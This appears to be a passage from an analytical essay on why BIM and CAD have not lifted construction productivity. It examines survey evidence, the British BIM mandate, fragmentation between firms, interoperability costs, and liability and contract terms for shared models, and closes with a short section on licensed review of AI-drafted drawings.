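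Franz and Messner (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of building information modeling on project performance*, ran regressions on more than 200 projects and found that, after allowing for complexity, projects that used BIM for more purposes were built faster, and their teams were more cohesive and rated the buildings' quality higher. The project page of the CPD Lab, a University of Florida research group, lists cost per unit of building among the outcomes examined, but reports gains only in speed, cohesion and quality. Faster delivery helps an owner who is paying interest or rent elsewhere, but it raises output per worker only if it also takes fewer hours of labor. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a team that works well together may find it easier to adopt BIM.

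Selection probably pushes the published figures up. In a thesis on BIM, Chelson reports site productivity gains of 5 to 40 percent from case studies, but notes that firms that measure their savings guard the numbers closely. The firms that do release figures are unlikely to be a random sample. In a less successful case, Ghosh observed crews installing equipment at a semiconductor plant and linked immature use of BIM to interrupted work, rework and wasted labour time.

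Some of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. In one McGraw-Hill survey, 62 percent of respondents reported a positive return on BIM, and Autodesk, which owns Revit, helped produce the 2009 edition of the publisher's surveys. In *Impact of BIM on Project Performance*, Hu and Chen (2023) asked 229 people in the industry to compare projects with and without BIM. The typical software vendor reported 90 percent fewer near misses on site with BIM, while the typical contractor reported eleven times as many. Neither figure is a believable measurement. Only 3.6 percent of the people approached gave a usable reply, and the answers were extremely skewed, so the survey mainly shows how much opinions about BIM depend on who is asked.

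### The British requirement

Britain offered a better chance to measure the effect, because its government made BIM compulsory on its own projects. In 2011 the government announced that it would require collaborative 3D BIM by 2016, and from April 2016 the rule covered all centrally procured public construction. The required standard, called Level 2, mainly obliged clients to define the information they wanted, firms to exchange files through a common data store, and designers to work in 3D models. The government introduced the requirement without formal legislation, according to an Institution of Civil Engineers briefing. Its later Construction Playbook told public clients to keep using the national BIM standards, according to BIMplus.

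The government claimed large savings for the policy. Coyle and Msulwa note that it reported savings of 20 percent on capital spending in 2015, measured against benchmarks from 2009 and 2010, and that a Cabinet Office report put the total at £3 billion between 2011 and 2015. These figures do not show how much BIM itself saved, since it was one of thirteen themes in the 2011 strategy, which together had a target of up to 20 percent. The comparison with earlier benchmarks also includes any change in contractors' bid prices and in the kinds of project the government bought. The reported savings also date from before the rule took effect.

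Innovate UK, a government agency, then commissioned PwC to measure the benefits project by project. PwC asked the people who had worked on the London office and the York flood barrier what each task would have taken without BIM, and put a monetary value on the difference.

| Savings from BIM (PwC) | London office | York flood barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Building and handover | 1.1% | 0.1% |
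| Design and building together | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Operation and maintenance, mostly forecast | 5.5% | 6.5% |

The savings were less than 2 percent of the combined cost of design and construction, compared with the 20 percent the government had reported. Most of the expected benefit is in running the finished buildings, because better records should make maintenance cheaper. Even that is uncertain in York, where it depends on the Environment Agency first collecting detailed data about the barrier. Any such gains would also mostly lower the owner's costs and do little for the builders' productivity.

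PwC regarded its figures as a lower bound. The firms believed that BIM had prevented clashes on site, but they could put a value on only one, a £6,500 clash in York. Some suppliers also had a reason not to report savings, since their contracts shared any savings with the client. Other parts of the method make BIM look better, because PwC left out what the firms spent on it and relied on their memory of the work and their guesses about what would have happened without BIM. With only two projects, it is unclear whether the figures are too high or too low overall.

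Later work did not settle how much BIM saved. The Centre for Digital Built Britain's *Assessment of the value of BIM* reports that after three years of compulsory use, senior people in industry and government were still asking for clarity about the benefits. The same centre commissioned KPMG's *The value of Information Management in the construction and infrastructure sector* (2021), which covers eleven case studies and estimates £5.10 to £6.00 of labour savings for every £1 spent on managing information. The reported cost savings range from 1.6 to 18 percent, but some apply only to design and others to construction or the whole project. KPMG warns that the cases are hard to compare and that the savings often come from wider changes that good data helped bring about, such as making components in factories.

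This evidence and the comparisons of similar projects suggest that BIM has typically saved about 0.5 to 2 percent of design and construction costs. Well-run projects may have saved 5 percent or more. A 2 percent saving on every project would have added 0.1 percent a year to productivity over the roughly twenty years since BIM began to spread, but most projects did not use it for many of those years.

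### Software investment across the industry

A gain this small is hard to find in national accounts, so weak productivity figures don't necessarily mean that the tools had no benefit. Construction in both the United States and Britain invested in computers and software for decades while its output per worker fell or stayed flat, and British construction's TFP also declined.

But construction firms did not buy much digital technology. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that software and research capital per employee in American construction is about a tenth of the level in the rest of the economy. Annual spending is low too. Daniel Davis, a building information specialist, cites a Gartner survey in ARCHITECT in which construction spent 1.0 percent of its revenue on technology, the lowest share among 20 industries, against an average of 3.3 percent. Even if every dollar of that saved three dollars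 elsewhere, firms would come out ahead by 2 percent of revenue.

The timing is also evidence against software as the cause of the decline, because productivity was already falling when the recorded investment began. At most, one can conclude that the investment was too small, or raised productivity too little, to reverse a fall that had other causes.

Coyle and Msulwa suggest that the gains may simply be late. Firms pay for training and reorganisation before they see results, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Some firm-level evidence supports this. One study collected by Gharaibeh and colleagues found that firms expected to lose 34 percent of their productivity when they started using BIM software and to gain 31 percent once they had trained their staff. Delay is a reasonable explanation for BIM in the 2010s, but it is much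 less convincing for CAD, which American architects were already using for half of their drawings by 1991.

Architecture and engineering firms are a better test than builders, because these firms did the drawing. Coyle and Msulwa find that the firms' measured productivity in Britain has grown about as slowly as construction's. They consider this even more surprising, because architecture and engineering are the most digitised part of the process.

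Davis argues that architects mostly sell their time, so when software cuts the hours a job needs, competition forces them to cut the fee. A firm that once charged £100,000 for 1,000 hours now charges £80,000 for 800, so it still earns £100 an hour and looks no more productive. This argument leaves out the adjustment statisticians make for price changes. If their index recorded that the same design had become 20 percent cheaper, they would count the old amount of output from 800 hours and report a gain of 25 percent. If the index followed hourly rates, they would report no gain. Coyle and Msulwa suspect that official indexes miss part of the recent fall in design prices. Some of CAD's savings may therefore be real but missing from the figures for design firms, as they are from those for builders.

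### Where the saved time went

Designers may also have spent the time they saved on more design. Revising an ink drawing meant scraping ink off the sheet, which discouraged late changes, whereas CAD made it easier to offer a client another version of a lobby. If this was common, faster drawing would have produced more revisions, more detailed drawings or more complicated buildings instead of cheaper ones.

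A direct test would count the hours, sheets and revisions that went into comparable buildings over several decades. Spending on design is a rougher guide. If designers had kept their output constant while their tools improved, design should have become a smaller share of what contractors buy. In British infrastructure, that share rose while design prices reportedly fell, so contractors bought considerably more design services. But Coyle and Msulwa describe how contractors cut their own technical staff and outsourced the work, so some of the increase was work they had previously done themselves rather than additional design.

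The evidence for more detailed design is stronger for BIM. Design costs rose in the industrial projects that Barlish studied and in both of the Swedish projects that Gharaibeh and colleagues analysed. The Swedish projects later recovered the money, with returns of 16 and 10 percent, and a substantial part of the benefit came from maintenance and energy use. In these cases BIM moved work into the design phase and added to it. But the designers in PwC's two projects and in the Korean subway study saved a few percent of their time.

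It is harder to say whether software made buildings more complex. Houses have become more elaborate, and Davis points out that clients and regulators have asked for safer, more accessible and more energy-efficient buildings. Designers would have had to meet those demands with or without computers. Software may still have encouraged complexity by making difficult shapes easier to draw, although it did much less to make them cheaper to build. This could matter more than any extra revisions, because construction cost seven to eleven times as much as design in PwC's two projects. If easier drawing led architects to design buildings that needed 1 percent more site work, the extra cost would equal 7 to 11 percent of the design budget, which is more than BIM saved on design in either project.

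Extra revisions and detail cannot explain much of construction's stagnation, though, because drawing was never a large enough share of costs. Even on the most generous figures in the table, designers could save about 5 percent of a project's cost, or spend it again on more design work. Design errors cost about 7 percent of contract value in a study that Gharaibeh and colleagues cite, while PwC could document savings during construction of 0.1 and 1.1 percent. Some of the gap between the cost of errors and the documented savings comes from clashes whose cost nobody estimated, and some from information lost when firms passed their work to one another.

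## Tracing how savings are lost between firms

Subcontractors commonly account for 80 percent of a British infrastructure project's value, so much of what a crew needs to know comes from another company. Coyle and Msulwa describe three kinds of fragmentation. Horizontal fragmentation separates the trades, since each winning bidder looks after its own package. Vertical fragmentation separates the stages of a project. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and a firm can save money by leaving a cost to whoever comes next. Longitudinal fragmentation separates one project from the next, because each has a new team.

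The firms are also small. Almost 25,000 companies work in British civil engineering, the vast majority with fewer than 25 employees. American architecture and engineering firms average 12 employees, general contractors 15, and specialist fabricators and suppliers 10, according to Chapman, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Chapman 2005). Land-use rules may help to keep American builders small. With firms this small, even an ordinary building needs many of them.

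### One moved duct

Suppose that after work has begun on the four-storey clinic, the structural engineer has to deepen a beam, and a duct must now go around it. The designers work for fixed fees and the contractors for fixed prices.

| Firm | What it does | What happens to the data | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural engineer | Changes the beam in its own model and sends out a copy | Possible loss of connections in the copy | The engineer |
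| Mechanical engineer | Reroutes the duct in different software | Re-entry of the beam, if the copy opens badly | The mechanical engineer |
| Architect | Checks the ceiling height and issues new flat drawings | Rechecking; loss of the links between beam, duct and ceiling | The architect |
| General contractor | Compares old and new sheets, then updates the estimate and schedule | Re-entry and rechecking | The client, through a change order |
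| Duct subcontractor | Makes new fabrication drawings and sends them back for approval | Re-entry, then rechecking by the designers | The client, or the subcontractor if the contractor rejects the claim |
| Owner's maintenance team | Looks for the duct ten years later | Loss, if nobody updated the final drawings | The owner |

The largest loss comes when the architect issues the drawings. Designers flatten a coordinated model back into sheets because, as Foundamental explains, officials approve drawings and contracts refer to them. Paul Teicholz, a Stanford engineer, described much the same routine in 2004 in AECbytes' *Labor-Productivity Declines in the Construction Industry*, and better design software has not removed it. At the time, firms plotted their CAD drawings on paper so that estimators could read them and type the quantities into another program.

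A large project repeats this sequence hundreds of times. One general contractor told Gallaher, O'Connor and colleagues (2004) that a project usually produces more than 200 requests for information, and their *Cost Analysis of Inadequate Interoperability in the U.S. Capital Facilities Industry* puts the number at 300 to 500 on many typical projects. One skyscraper project employed five people full time on site to manage the paperwork.

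Improving this exchange would require extra work from some firms, while others would gain most from it. If Barlish's figures for industrial projects held on a $10 million project with design at 8.5 percent of the cost, designers would spend about $260,000 more and contractors about $460,000 less. The project would cost less overall, but an architect on a fixed fee would lose money. A contractor that set its price before anyone knew of the saving would keep the difference. The client benefits only when bidders expect the saving and lower their bids to compete for the work.

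### What incompatible software costs

Interoperability is the ability of different programs and firms to exchange data without loss or retyping. Gallaher and colleagues, working for NIST, estimated that poor interoperability cost the American industry $15.8 billion in 2002, counting commercial, institutional and industrial buildings but not houses, roads or bridges.

They collected information from 105 people at 70 organisations on what firms spent on duplicate systems, retyping, checking and delays. They compared this spending with that of a hypothetical industry in which somebody enters each piece of data once and everyone else can use it immediately. They used the difference to calculate average costs per square foot for each type of firm and each stage of a building's life. They then multiplied these averages by the 1.1 billion square feet built in 2002 or, for the costs of running buildings,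 by the nearly 37 billion square feet of existing buildings.

| Who bore the cost | Design and construction | Operation and maintenance | Total | Share of yearly receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architects and engineers | $1.15 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.17 billion | 1.1% |
| General contractors | $1.75 billion | $0.05 billion | $1.80 billion | 0.9% |
| Specialist fabricators and suppliers | $2.20 billion | none | $2.20 billion | 1.2% |
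| Owners and operators | $1.62 billion | $9.03 billion | $10.65 billion | 2.8% of new construction |

Owners of finished buildings bore most of the total, including $4.8 billion for verifying information during operation and maintenance. That cost hardly affects construction productivity. Design and construction account for $6.7 billion, or 1.8 percent of the $374 billion of building work in 2002. Retyping is a small part of that $6.7 billion. The amounts Chapman lists for the four groups add up to about $1.4 billion, less than 0.4 percent of the value of the work.

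The estimate could be too high or too low. The participants responded to invitations from trade associations and at conferences, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. Only five participants worked for fabricators and suppliers, and their answers produced the $2.2 billion figure. The estimate also measures losses against perfect exchange, which no real software would achieve. But Gallaher and colleagues left out lost opportunities because they could not measure them reliably, and they consider their total conservative.

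ENR's *Study of Data Roadblocks Costs Tags Capital Facilities Industry* (2004) reports that a similar study by the same research firm put the cost of poor interoperability in the car and electronics industries at about 1.25 percent of the value of shipments. Construction firms lost about the same share of their receipts. But manufacturing productivity rose severalfold over decades when construction's stagnated, so incompatible software cannot by itself explain the difference in productivity growth.

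Doe, Kaur and colleagues (2024) still cite the 2004 figure as the American cost in *Ecosystem Interoperability for the Architecture, Engineering, Construction & Operations (AECO) Sector*. The figure predates nearly all of the growth in BIM, so it can't show how much of the loss BIM has since removed.

### Why a common file format did not solve the problem

For more than twenty-five years, the construction industry has had an open standard, Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), for describing the parts of a building and how they relate, so that a model made in one company's software can open in another's. Doe and colleagues recount that an industry alliance announced the project in 1994 as "The End of Babel" in a promotional video. The first definitions followed in 1998.

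The IFC file standard has worked less well than its sponsors hoped. For *Reference study of IFC software support*, Noardo, Krijnen and colleagues (2020) recruited volunteers to open the same standard files in different programs and report how each program handled the shapes and the data attached to them. The results were inconsistent, with few patterns that could help anyone fix the problems. This is partly because IFC allows several descriptions of the same object. A designer's software can record the layers of a wall as a list of materials belonging to one wall, or as several separate parts. Both are valid, but a program written for one may handle the other badly.

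Newer software has not removed these faults. *Architectural and Structural Interoperability in the BIM Design Workflow* (2025) reports tests on the model of a concrete residential building in Palermo. Moving the model into structural analysis software through IFC left slabs that no longer joined anything and supports with missing data. In one program, several parts of the building disappeared. The paper also reports that a direct link between two Autodesk programs kept the shapes but needed manual corrections to the connections and supports. An architect's model shows solid walls and slabs, while the engineer's calculation needs a skeleton of lines and joints, so some translation would remain even if both worked for one firm and used only one company's software.

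Software vendors have mixed motives for supporting IFC. Doe and colleagues point out that good support makes it easier for customers to leave. They add that researchers have widely reported the official certification tests to be unreliable. Many designers avoid the problem by exchanging files in Autodesk Revit's format, which works only if everybody on the project can use Revit.

A file that opens correctly may still lack information the next user needs. For example, a maintenance team needs to know which valve serves which room, but the designer may never have recorded it. According to *A Categorical Approach to Semantic Interoperability across Building Lifecycle* (2026), software cannot automatically translate design data in IFC into Brick, a format for operating buildings, so owners lose information at handover. Coyle and Msulwa describe operations teams rebuilding much of the model of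 the finished structure at great expense, which is consistent with owners bearing a large share of the costs in the NIST estimate.

*Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle was economic, not technical. Everyone benefits from a shared standard, but each firm pays its own cost of using it properly, and firms that work together on a single project have no lasting relationship through which to recover that cost. The Palermo tests show that the technical faults are real, but vendors would probably have fixed more of them in a quarter of a century if firms had stood to gain enough from clean IFC files to demand them.

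### Why firms wait for one another

In *Modeling Systemic Innovation in Design and Construction Networks*, Taylor and Levitt (2005) call an innovation systemic if it requires several specialist firms to change their work together. They studied 82 firms in more than one country that were adopting one such innovation, three-dimensional CAD. A systemic innovation can fail because of one partner, whereas a tool that helps a single firm spreads as each firm sees the benefit.

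Suppose 70 percent of firms use BIM, roughly the share that McGraw-Hill reported for North America in 2012, and a client chooses five firms without asking about it. The chance that all five use BIM is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent. With ten firms, it is under 3 percent. The real odds are better because clients who want BIM ask for it, but even when most firms use BIM, there may be few projects on which every firm does.

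Lowest-price bidding makes the problem worse. A duct subcontractor might spend $10,000 to join the shared model, which would save it $4,000 and the other firms $25,000. The project would gain $19,000, but the subcontractor's costs would rise by $6,000. If it added that to a $500,000 bid, it may lose the job to a rival that sends paper drawings. The general contractor could pay the $6,000 and still come out ahead, but only if it predicted the saving before choosing its subcontractors and then persuaded the firms that benefit to share it.

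New methods also carry a risk of failure. Potter points out that subcontractors work from fairly sparse drawings and fill in the rest from experience, so an unfamiliar method needs extra design work and training, and a misunderstanding can push a project far over budget. Teicholz writes in AECbytes that when separate firms design and build, each often sees its share of the potential gain as too small to justify the risk.

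If these were the only obstacles, a client powerful enough to require BIM from everyone should have seen large savings. The British government was such a client, yet PwC found savings of less than 2 percent on the two projects it studied. Incomplete adoption by subcontractors may have held the savings down, but it is just as likely that BIM could not have saved much more.

When a team disbands after a project, its firms lose much of the reward for learning to work together. Suppose five firms spend $40,000 agreeing on how to name components, who checks what and which details the fabricator needs, and that this saves them $10,000 on each project. They gain $60,000 if they stay together for ten projects but lose $30,000 if they disband after one. Gallaher and colleagues give the same reason for the lack of investment in long-term solutions, and add that new teams need time before they work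 well together. Each firm keeps its own experience, so an electrician still gets better at wiring and an architect at designing clinics, but the firms lose their shared knowledge of how to work with one another.

### What changed around 1970

Separate trades, competitive bids and temporary teams all existed before 1970, when American construction productivity was still growing. Constant fragmentation could have kept productivity lower, but it could not have turned growth into decline. So either fragmentation got worse, or the available improvements became harder for a fragmented industry to use.

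There is good evidence that the problem became worse in Britain. After the Second World War, large nationalised companies such as British Railways and the Central Electricity Generating Board employed their own technical staff and ran their own laboratories. The engineers' professional body fixed consultants' fees and forbade them to compete on price. After the 1979 election, the government privatised the companies, deregulated engineering consultancy and outsourced much of the technical work. Contractors, now under pressure to offer low prices, sold their equipment and replaced many of their engineers and estimators with commercial managers and contract specialists. These changes began about a decade after American productivity turned down, so they cannot explain the American downturn. They may help to explain Britain's weak record since 1997, when the productivity series that Coyle and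 Msulwa use begins.

Buildings may also have come to need more firms. Six firms form 15 pairs that might have to coordinate, and ten firms form 45, so adding a few specialists for more elaborate heating, wiring or fire protection could add a lot of checking. This explanation would fit the dates if the number of specialists on a typical American project rose sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, but it remains a guess without a count of firms per project over time.

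The kind of improvement available probably changed too. A power saw or a concrete pump saves labour for the firm that buys it, whatever the other firms on site do, while a shared building model saves most when every firm uses it. Fragmentation could therefore have mattered little while progress came from machines, and much more once it depended on sharing information. This would explain why BIM has produced modest gains, but not why productivity began to fall before most builders owned a computer.

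The measured losses are also too small to explain the downturn. If poor data exchange had cost nothing in 1970 and 1.8 percent of the value of construction by 2002, it would have lowered productivity growth by about 0.06 percentage points a year, a small fraction of the official decline. The NIST study did not measure other costs of fragmentation, such as preparing losing bids, administering contracts and repeating the same learning on each project. These might be several times larger than the data exchange costs, but they could account for the decline only if they had also risen quickly after 1970.

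### Whether integrated firms gain more

If divisions between firms absorb the savings from BIM, projects with fewer divisions should save more. Design-build contracts allow a partial test, because one company or partnership is responsible for both design and construction. Chapman describes a study of more than 600 projects that compared these contracts with traditional bidding. The design-build teams made significantly more use of recommended practices, including team building and design and information technology. But larger projects were more likely to be design-build, so the difference may partly reflect bigger firms and budgets. Greater use of these practices also doesn't show that the same software saved more money under a design-build contract.

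Teicholz pointed to power plants, where clients are larger than in most building work. He reported that the capital cost of a plant per unit of electricity fell steadily over the decade before 2004, while costs in commercial building and housing rose. Large clients can insist on common systems and hire the same firms again, but cheaper turbines could also explain much of the fall in plant costs.

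Laing O'Rourke, a British contractor, has gone further by investing in factories that make components for its own projects. It aims to move 70 percent of construction off site and claims a 60 percent gain in process efficiency and a 30 percent saving in time. The claimed gains combine any benefit from better data with the benefits of making parts indoors with machines. Coyle and Msulwa name several large clients and contractors that have built similar systems or reorganised their supply chains, but find that few others have followed.

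There is even less evidence on stable teams. Franz and Messner found a link between BIM use and cohesive teams, but either could cause the other. Integration does seem to help firms adopt BIM, which matters when a tool needs every partner to use it. How much integration adds to the savings is still unknown, and it has a drawback, because separate firms divide the liability for mistakes.

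## Finding out who answers for errors in a shared model

The divisions between firms also determine who pays when something goes wrong, and Foundamental argues that this is why the divisions exist. A client can hold a firm to account only if it can show what that firm agreed to do, so each firm answers only for its own part of the building. On this view, information is lost at each handover because responsibilities are kept separate, and a model that everyone edits would make it less clear who is responsible for what.

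If this is right, firms had good reasons not to share their models, and better file formats alone would have changed little. Whether it is right depends on what the law and insurers require of each firm, and on how often anyone has had to pay for an error in a model.

### Why designers turn the model back into drawings

Designers commonly build a three-dimensional model for their own use and generate from it the two-dimensional sheets their contract requires. AIA Contract Documents' *Digital Documents Guide*, which explains the American Institute of Architects' standard forms, adds that designers who do share the model usually attach a disclaimer that nobody may rely on it. A contractor who wants to plan the work in three dimensions may therefore have to build a second model.

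Permit officials have authority to approve drawings but not models, and construction contracts are another obstacle. The contractor promises to build what the contract documents show, and the parties can change those documents only by a formal step such as a change order. A drawing sheet stays the same until someone reissues it, but designers may change a model hundreds or thousands of times a day. If the live model were a contract document, each change would require a formal modification, and the contractor could never be sure which version it had promised to build.

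British firms do much the same, even for clients who have required BIM. Hallam's *Disclaimer* quotes tender documents in which the models are "for information only" and the drawings take precedence. Such a client pays for a model that bidders cannot safely use to set their prices.

Designers also reduce models to 2D drawings when they work with one another, so liability is not the only cause. In *With so many tech advances, why has AEC productivity growth stalled?*, Dougherty (2019), a practising structural engineer, describes architects who spend hundreds of hours on a model, then print it in 2D for the engineer, whose drafters build another model and print that too. He mostly blames incompatible software and old working habits.

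### What each firm stands to lose

By stamping a document with a professional seal, a licensed architect or engineer accepts responsibility for it. Under the *Rules of Conduct* of the US National Council of Architectural Registration Boards, architects may seal work that they prepared, work by people under their responsible control, and in some cases another registered architect's work that they have reviewed. If a duct subcontractor has rerouted the ducts in half a ceiling in a shared model, the architect neither prepared that work nor controlled the person who did. Sealing a fixed set of sheets is much safer than sealing a file that several firms can edit.

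The standard of care is the skill that a competent professional would normally use in the same situation. An engineer who misses a clash that most good engineers would also have missed is not negligent, and someone else bears the cost. A model with dimensions to the millimetre can look like a promise of more than normal professional skill. The National Society of Professional Engineers reports that clients increasingly write the "best" or "highest" standard of care into contracts, which can expand a firm's liability beyond what insurers usually cover.

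The Spearin doctrine, from a 1918 Supreme Court case, also protects American contractors. Spearin was building a dry dock for the navy and had rerouted a sewer exactly as the government's plans required. The sewer later burst and flooded the site, and the court held the government responsible. Under the doctrine, an owner who supplies plans implicitly promises that they are sound, and a contractor who follows them does not pay for their defects. The owner may recover the money from the designer only if the designer fell short of the standard of care.

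Spearin works best when it is clear who designed what. If a subcontractor helped route the ducts in a shared model and they don't fit, the owner can argue that the subcontractor was following its own design. Contractors therefore have a reason to stay out of the design model, and owners have a reason to label it "for information only" to avoid promising that all of it is right.

Professional liability insurance pays for a designer's negligent mistakes but usually not for promises that go further than the law requires. Insurers also advise designers to stay out of the contractor's methods and order of work, according to *BIM Lawsuit Offers Cautionary Tale* (Post, 2011). But the order of work is among the most useful things a model can show. In Britain, the Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT, 2025), which publishes standard building contracts, suggests that clients consider asking whether a contractor's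 professional policy covers producing and delivering models.

Some specialist contractors also have a commercial reason to hold back. *Legal Considerations Associated with Building Information Modeling* gives the example of a plumbing or electrical firm whose detailed design stays in the owner's model after the job, so a competitor might find it there.

### What the BIM clauses allow

Lawyers and trade bodies have written standard clauses for BIM, most of which limit who may rely on the model and for what. The AIA offers four forms, and only E201 allows a model to become a contract document. Under E201, the parties save a "model version", a copy that nobody changes, and name one version of a particular portion, such as the steel frame, as part of the contract. Designers can keep editing the live model, and a formal modification is needed only when they issue a new version to build from.

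The AIA forms also limit what firms may use the model for. The parties list its uses in advance and agree to rely on it only for those. If they list clash checking but not estimating, a contractor who orders plasterboard using quantities from the model does so at its own risk. A separate table gives each component a level of development, which indicates how exactly it is modelled. A duct at a low level has roughly the right size and position, enough to reserve space in the ceiling, while one at a high level has the dimensions and joints that a fabricator needs.

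ConsensusDocs, a coalition of more than 40 construction associations, publishes a rival addendum called the 301. Building Design + Construction's *ConsensusDOCs Addendum takes the worry out of using BIM software* reports that architects worried about contractors trusting the model's dimensions too much. The addendum lets the parties agree to rely on all dimensions, only those labelled in the model, or none. In its guidebook, ConsensusDocs (2015) recommends the addendum when the owner and the main firms, including major subcontractors, commit to modelling very early.

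The British equivalent is the Construction Industry Council's (CIC) BIM Protocol, first published in 2013. The second edition's responsibility matrix lists who must produce which information, when and to what level of definition. UK BIM Framework's *Information protocol to support BS EN ISO 19650-2* (2021) builds on the CIC text. Under this template, a firm is not liable if someone uses its model outside the "permitted purpose", which depends on why the firm made the model and how much information it was meant to contain. The firm also does not promise that its files will work in anyone else's software.

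| Form | Who receives the model | What they may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| AIA E201 | All project firms | Agreed uses; one frozen version of a portion can be a contract document |
| AIA E202 | All project firms | Agreed uses; the model cannot be a contract document |
| AIA E401 and E402 | Only the design team (E401) or only the construction team (E402) | Uses agreed within that team |
| ConsensusDocs 301 | Firms that commit to modelling | All dimensions, labelled dimensions or none |
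| UK BIM Framework template | Firms whose contracts include it | Uses that match the purpose and detail of the model |

Firms often leave these clauses out or combine them badly with the main contract. *BIM Protocol Mark 2* (2018), by the law firm CMS, cites a British survey in which 74 percent of respondents used BIM but only 29 percent used the CIC protocol. The UK BIM Framework's protocol template takes precedence over the rest of the contract unless the contract provides otherwise, but under JCT's terms no other document can override the main conditions. CMS points out that if the main contract takes precedence, the protocol's overriding provisions fail. A JCT contract also includes a protocol only if the parties name it. *The Winfield Rock Report* found too many contracts with undefined phrases, such as a promise to deliver a project "to BIM Level 2", and describes disputes that followed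 from vague documents.

A client with enough bargaining power can assign responsibility for errors in a shared model. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Building Information Modeling (BIM) List of Design, Preconstruction and Construction Services* makes the architect ultimately responsible for the model's content and accuracy, although the general contractor adds to it. So neither the seal nor the standard of care prevents a designer from taking responsibility for a shared model.

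### How often models lead to disputes

Insurers recorded the first known claim over an architect's use of BIM on a university life-sciences building in the United States. According to Post, the architect and the mechanical engineer had fitted the ducts and pipes into a very tight ceiling space in the model. The parts would fit only if installed in a particular order, and nobody told the contractor. The contractor ran out of room with about 70 percent of the work assembled. The contractor sued the owner, the owner sued the architect, and the insurer, XL, brought in the engineer. The architect, engineer and contractor shared the cost of a settlement of millions of dollars.

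The model was accurate. The dispute was about information that never reached the site, and a disclaimer on the model would not have made the ducts fit. Building's *Lack of communication and poor project management was to blame* adds that the team had produced 2D documents for construction. Designers are usually advised to leave sequencing to the contractor, but that advice worked against them here because the contractor needed to know the sequence.

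Trant v Mott MacDonald (2017), the first reported British case to involve BIM, arose from a payment dispute rather than a design error. One firm cut off the other's access to the project's shared data store, and the court ordered it to restore access while the dispute continued, on condition that a sum of money was paid into court. Firms that share a data store can lose access to their working documents in a payment dispute, a risk they did not face with paper drawings.

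*When BIM goes wrong* cites a 2018 industry report in which the use or ownership of BIM caused about 3 percent of construction disputes. That is a small share, given how many British firms were using BIM by then. But Rebecca Shorter, a partner at the law firm White & Case, says that BIM was often one problem among several in her cases, and that BIM problems have become more common on delayed projects. A count of disputes by main cause could therefore miss many of these problems.

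Designers' worries may be justified even though there are few disputes. A firm that tells everyone not to rely on its model gives them little ground to sue over it, so disclaimers may partly explain the low number. Insurers also settle privately. XL avoided a trial because it thought any jury would struggle to follow the case. A better test would compare claims and design fees on projects where firms accept responsibility for the model, as in Massachusetts, with those on similar projects where they refuse it.

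Even a modest risk can stop firms from sharing a model. Suppose that on a $10 million project, making the model safe for the contractor to rely on would cost the architect $30,000 in extra work and expose it to a 1-in-200 chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of a claim is $5,000, so the architect would need at least $35,000 to agree. If the contractor would save $50,000 by not building its own model, both firms could gain from a deal. But on a traditionally bid project, the architect agrees its fee with the owner before anyone has chosen a contractor, so the contractor cannot offer to pay for the model at that point. The architect can add a disclaimer instead, at no cost. The main obstacle in this example is that nobody pays the architect to accept the liability, even though its expected cost is small.

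The Spearin rule dates from 1918, long before American construction productivity began to fall, so liability, like fragmentation, cannot by itself explain the decline. The later gains from BIM that liability could have prevented are also limited. If trusted models had removed all the costs of poor data exchange in the NIST study, 1.8 percent of the value of building work, and half of the 7 percent that one study attributed to design errors, the saving would have been a little over 5 percent, or less than 0.2 percent a year over thirty years.

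### Contracts that share the risk

Integrated project delivery tries to remove the reason for disclaimers. The owner, the designer and the builder sign one contract, agree on a target cost and share any savings. They often agree not to sue one another over ordinary mistakes. If the clinic has a target of $10 million but costs $9.6 million, and the firms keep half the difference, an architect with a quarter of the firms' share receives $50,000. That would cover the $35,000 for a reliable model in the earlier example.

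Few results have been measured, and the contract changes so much at once that it is hard to say what produced any saving. Builders join the project earlier and firms may choose their partners more carefully, so the liability terms may explain little of an integrated project's success. The comparison of design-build with traditional bidding that Chapman describes has the same problem.

In a yearly survey reported in NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), companies that insure architects and engineers describe design-build as fast and efficient but say that it blurs the boundaries of responsibility. Several have had faster losses from aggressive versions of it. Those losses do not necessarily mean more errors, because a design-builder that has promised a fixed price may make a claim against its own designer for an overrun that an owner would once have paid.

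Insurance probably helps to keep risk-sharing contracts rare. Most policies cover one firm's negligence, while firms that share every gain and loss need cover for the whole project. Simmons & Simmons' *The implications of BIM for construction professionals and insurers* suggests that a fully shared model might push the industry towards single-project policies. But the insurers in NSPE's survey prefer to keep risks within each firm's own policy, and some report more claims from project-specific cover. Owners also have reasons for caution. They must choose the builder before they have a price to compare, and public bidding rules may not allow that. An owner who builds once in twenty years also has little use for experience in negotiating such a contract.

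Publishers of standard contracts let firms adopt parts of the method separately. ConsensusDocs offers a three-party agreement with shared savings, but its BIM addendum works without one. It later added a form for lean construction, a set of methods for cutting waste, that also works with an ordinary contract. Building Design + Construction's *ConsensusDocs coalition publishes new lean addendum* quotes the chair of the group that wrote the form as saying that lean tools have demonstrably raised productivity. This is weak evidence because the chair was promoting the form.

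### Who answers for AI's mistakes

Professional bodies have applied the existing rules to AI. NCARB adopted a position on AI in 2024 (Martins 2024, *Architecture board weighs in on AI use in the profession*). Its main demand is that any regulation must keep the licensed practitioner in responsible control and accountable for everything under the seal (Building Enclosure, *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*). The insurers in NSPE's 2025 survey likewise say that a licensed professional must verify AI's work just as they would an intern's.

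The rule limits how much time AI can save in design, because someone with a licence still has to check the result. Suppose a set of 100 sheets takes 1,000 hours to draw and 100 hours to review. If AI did all the drawing, the total would fall from 1,100 hours to 100. If reviewers had to spend twice as long checking AI's sheets, the total would be 200 hours, which is still a saving of more than four-fifths, provided the reviewers can find the errors.

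AI also avoids a difficulty that held back BIM, the need for other firms to trust a new kind of document. An architect who drafts with AI can still issue ordinary sealed sheets. A contractor can use AI to count the doors on those sheets at its own risk, much as it now counts them by hand.

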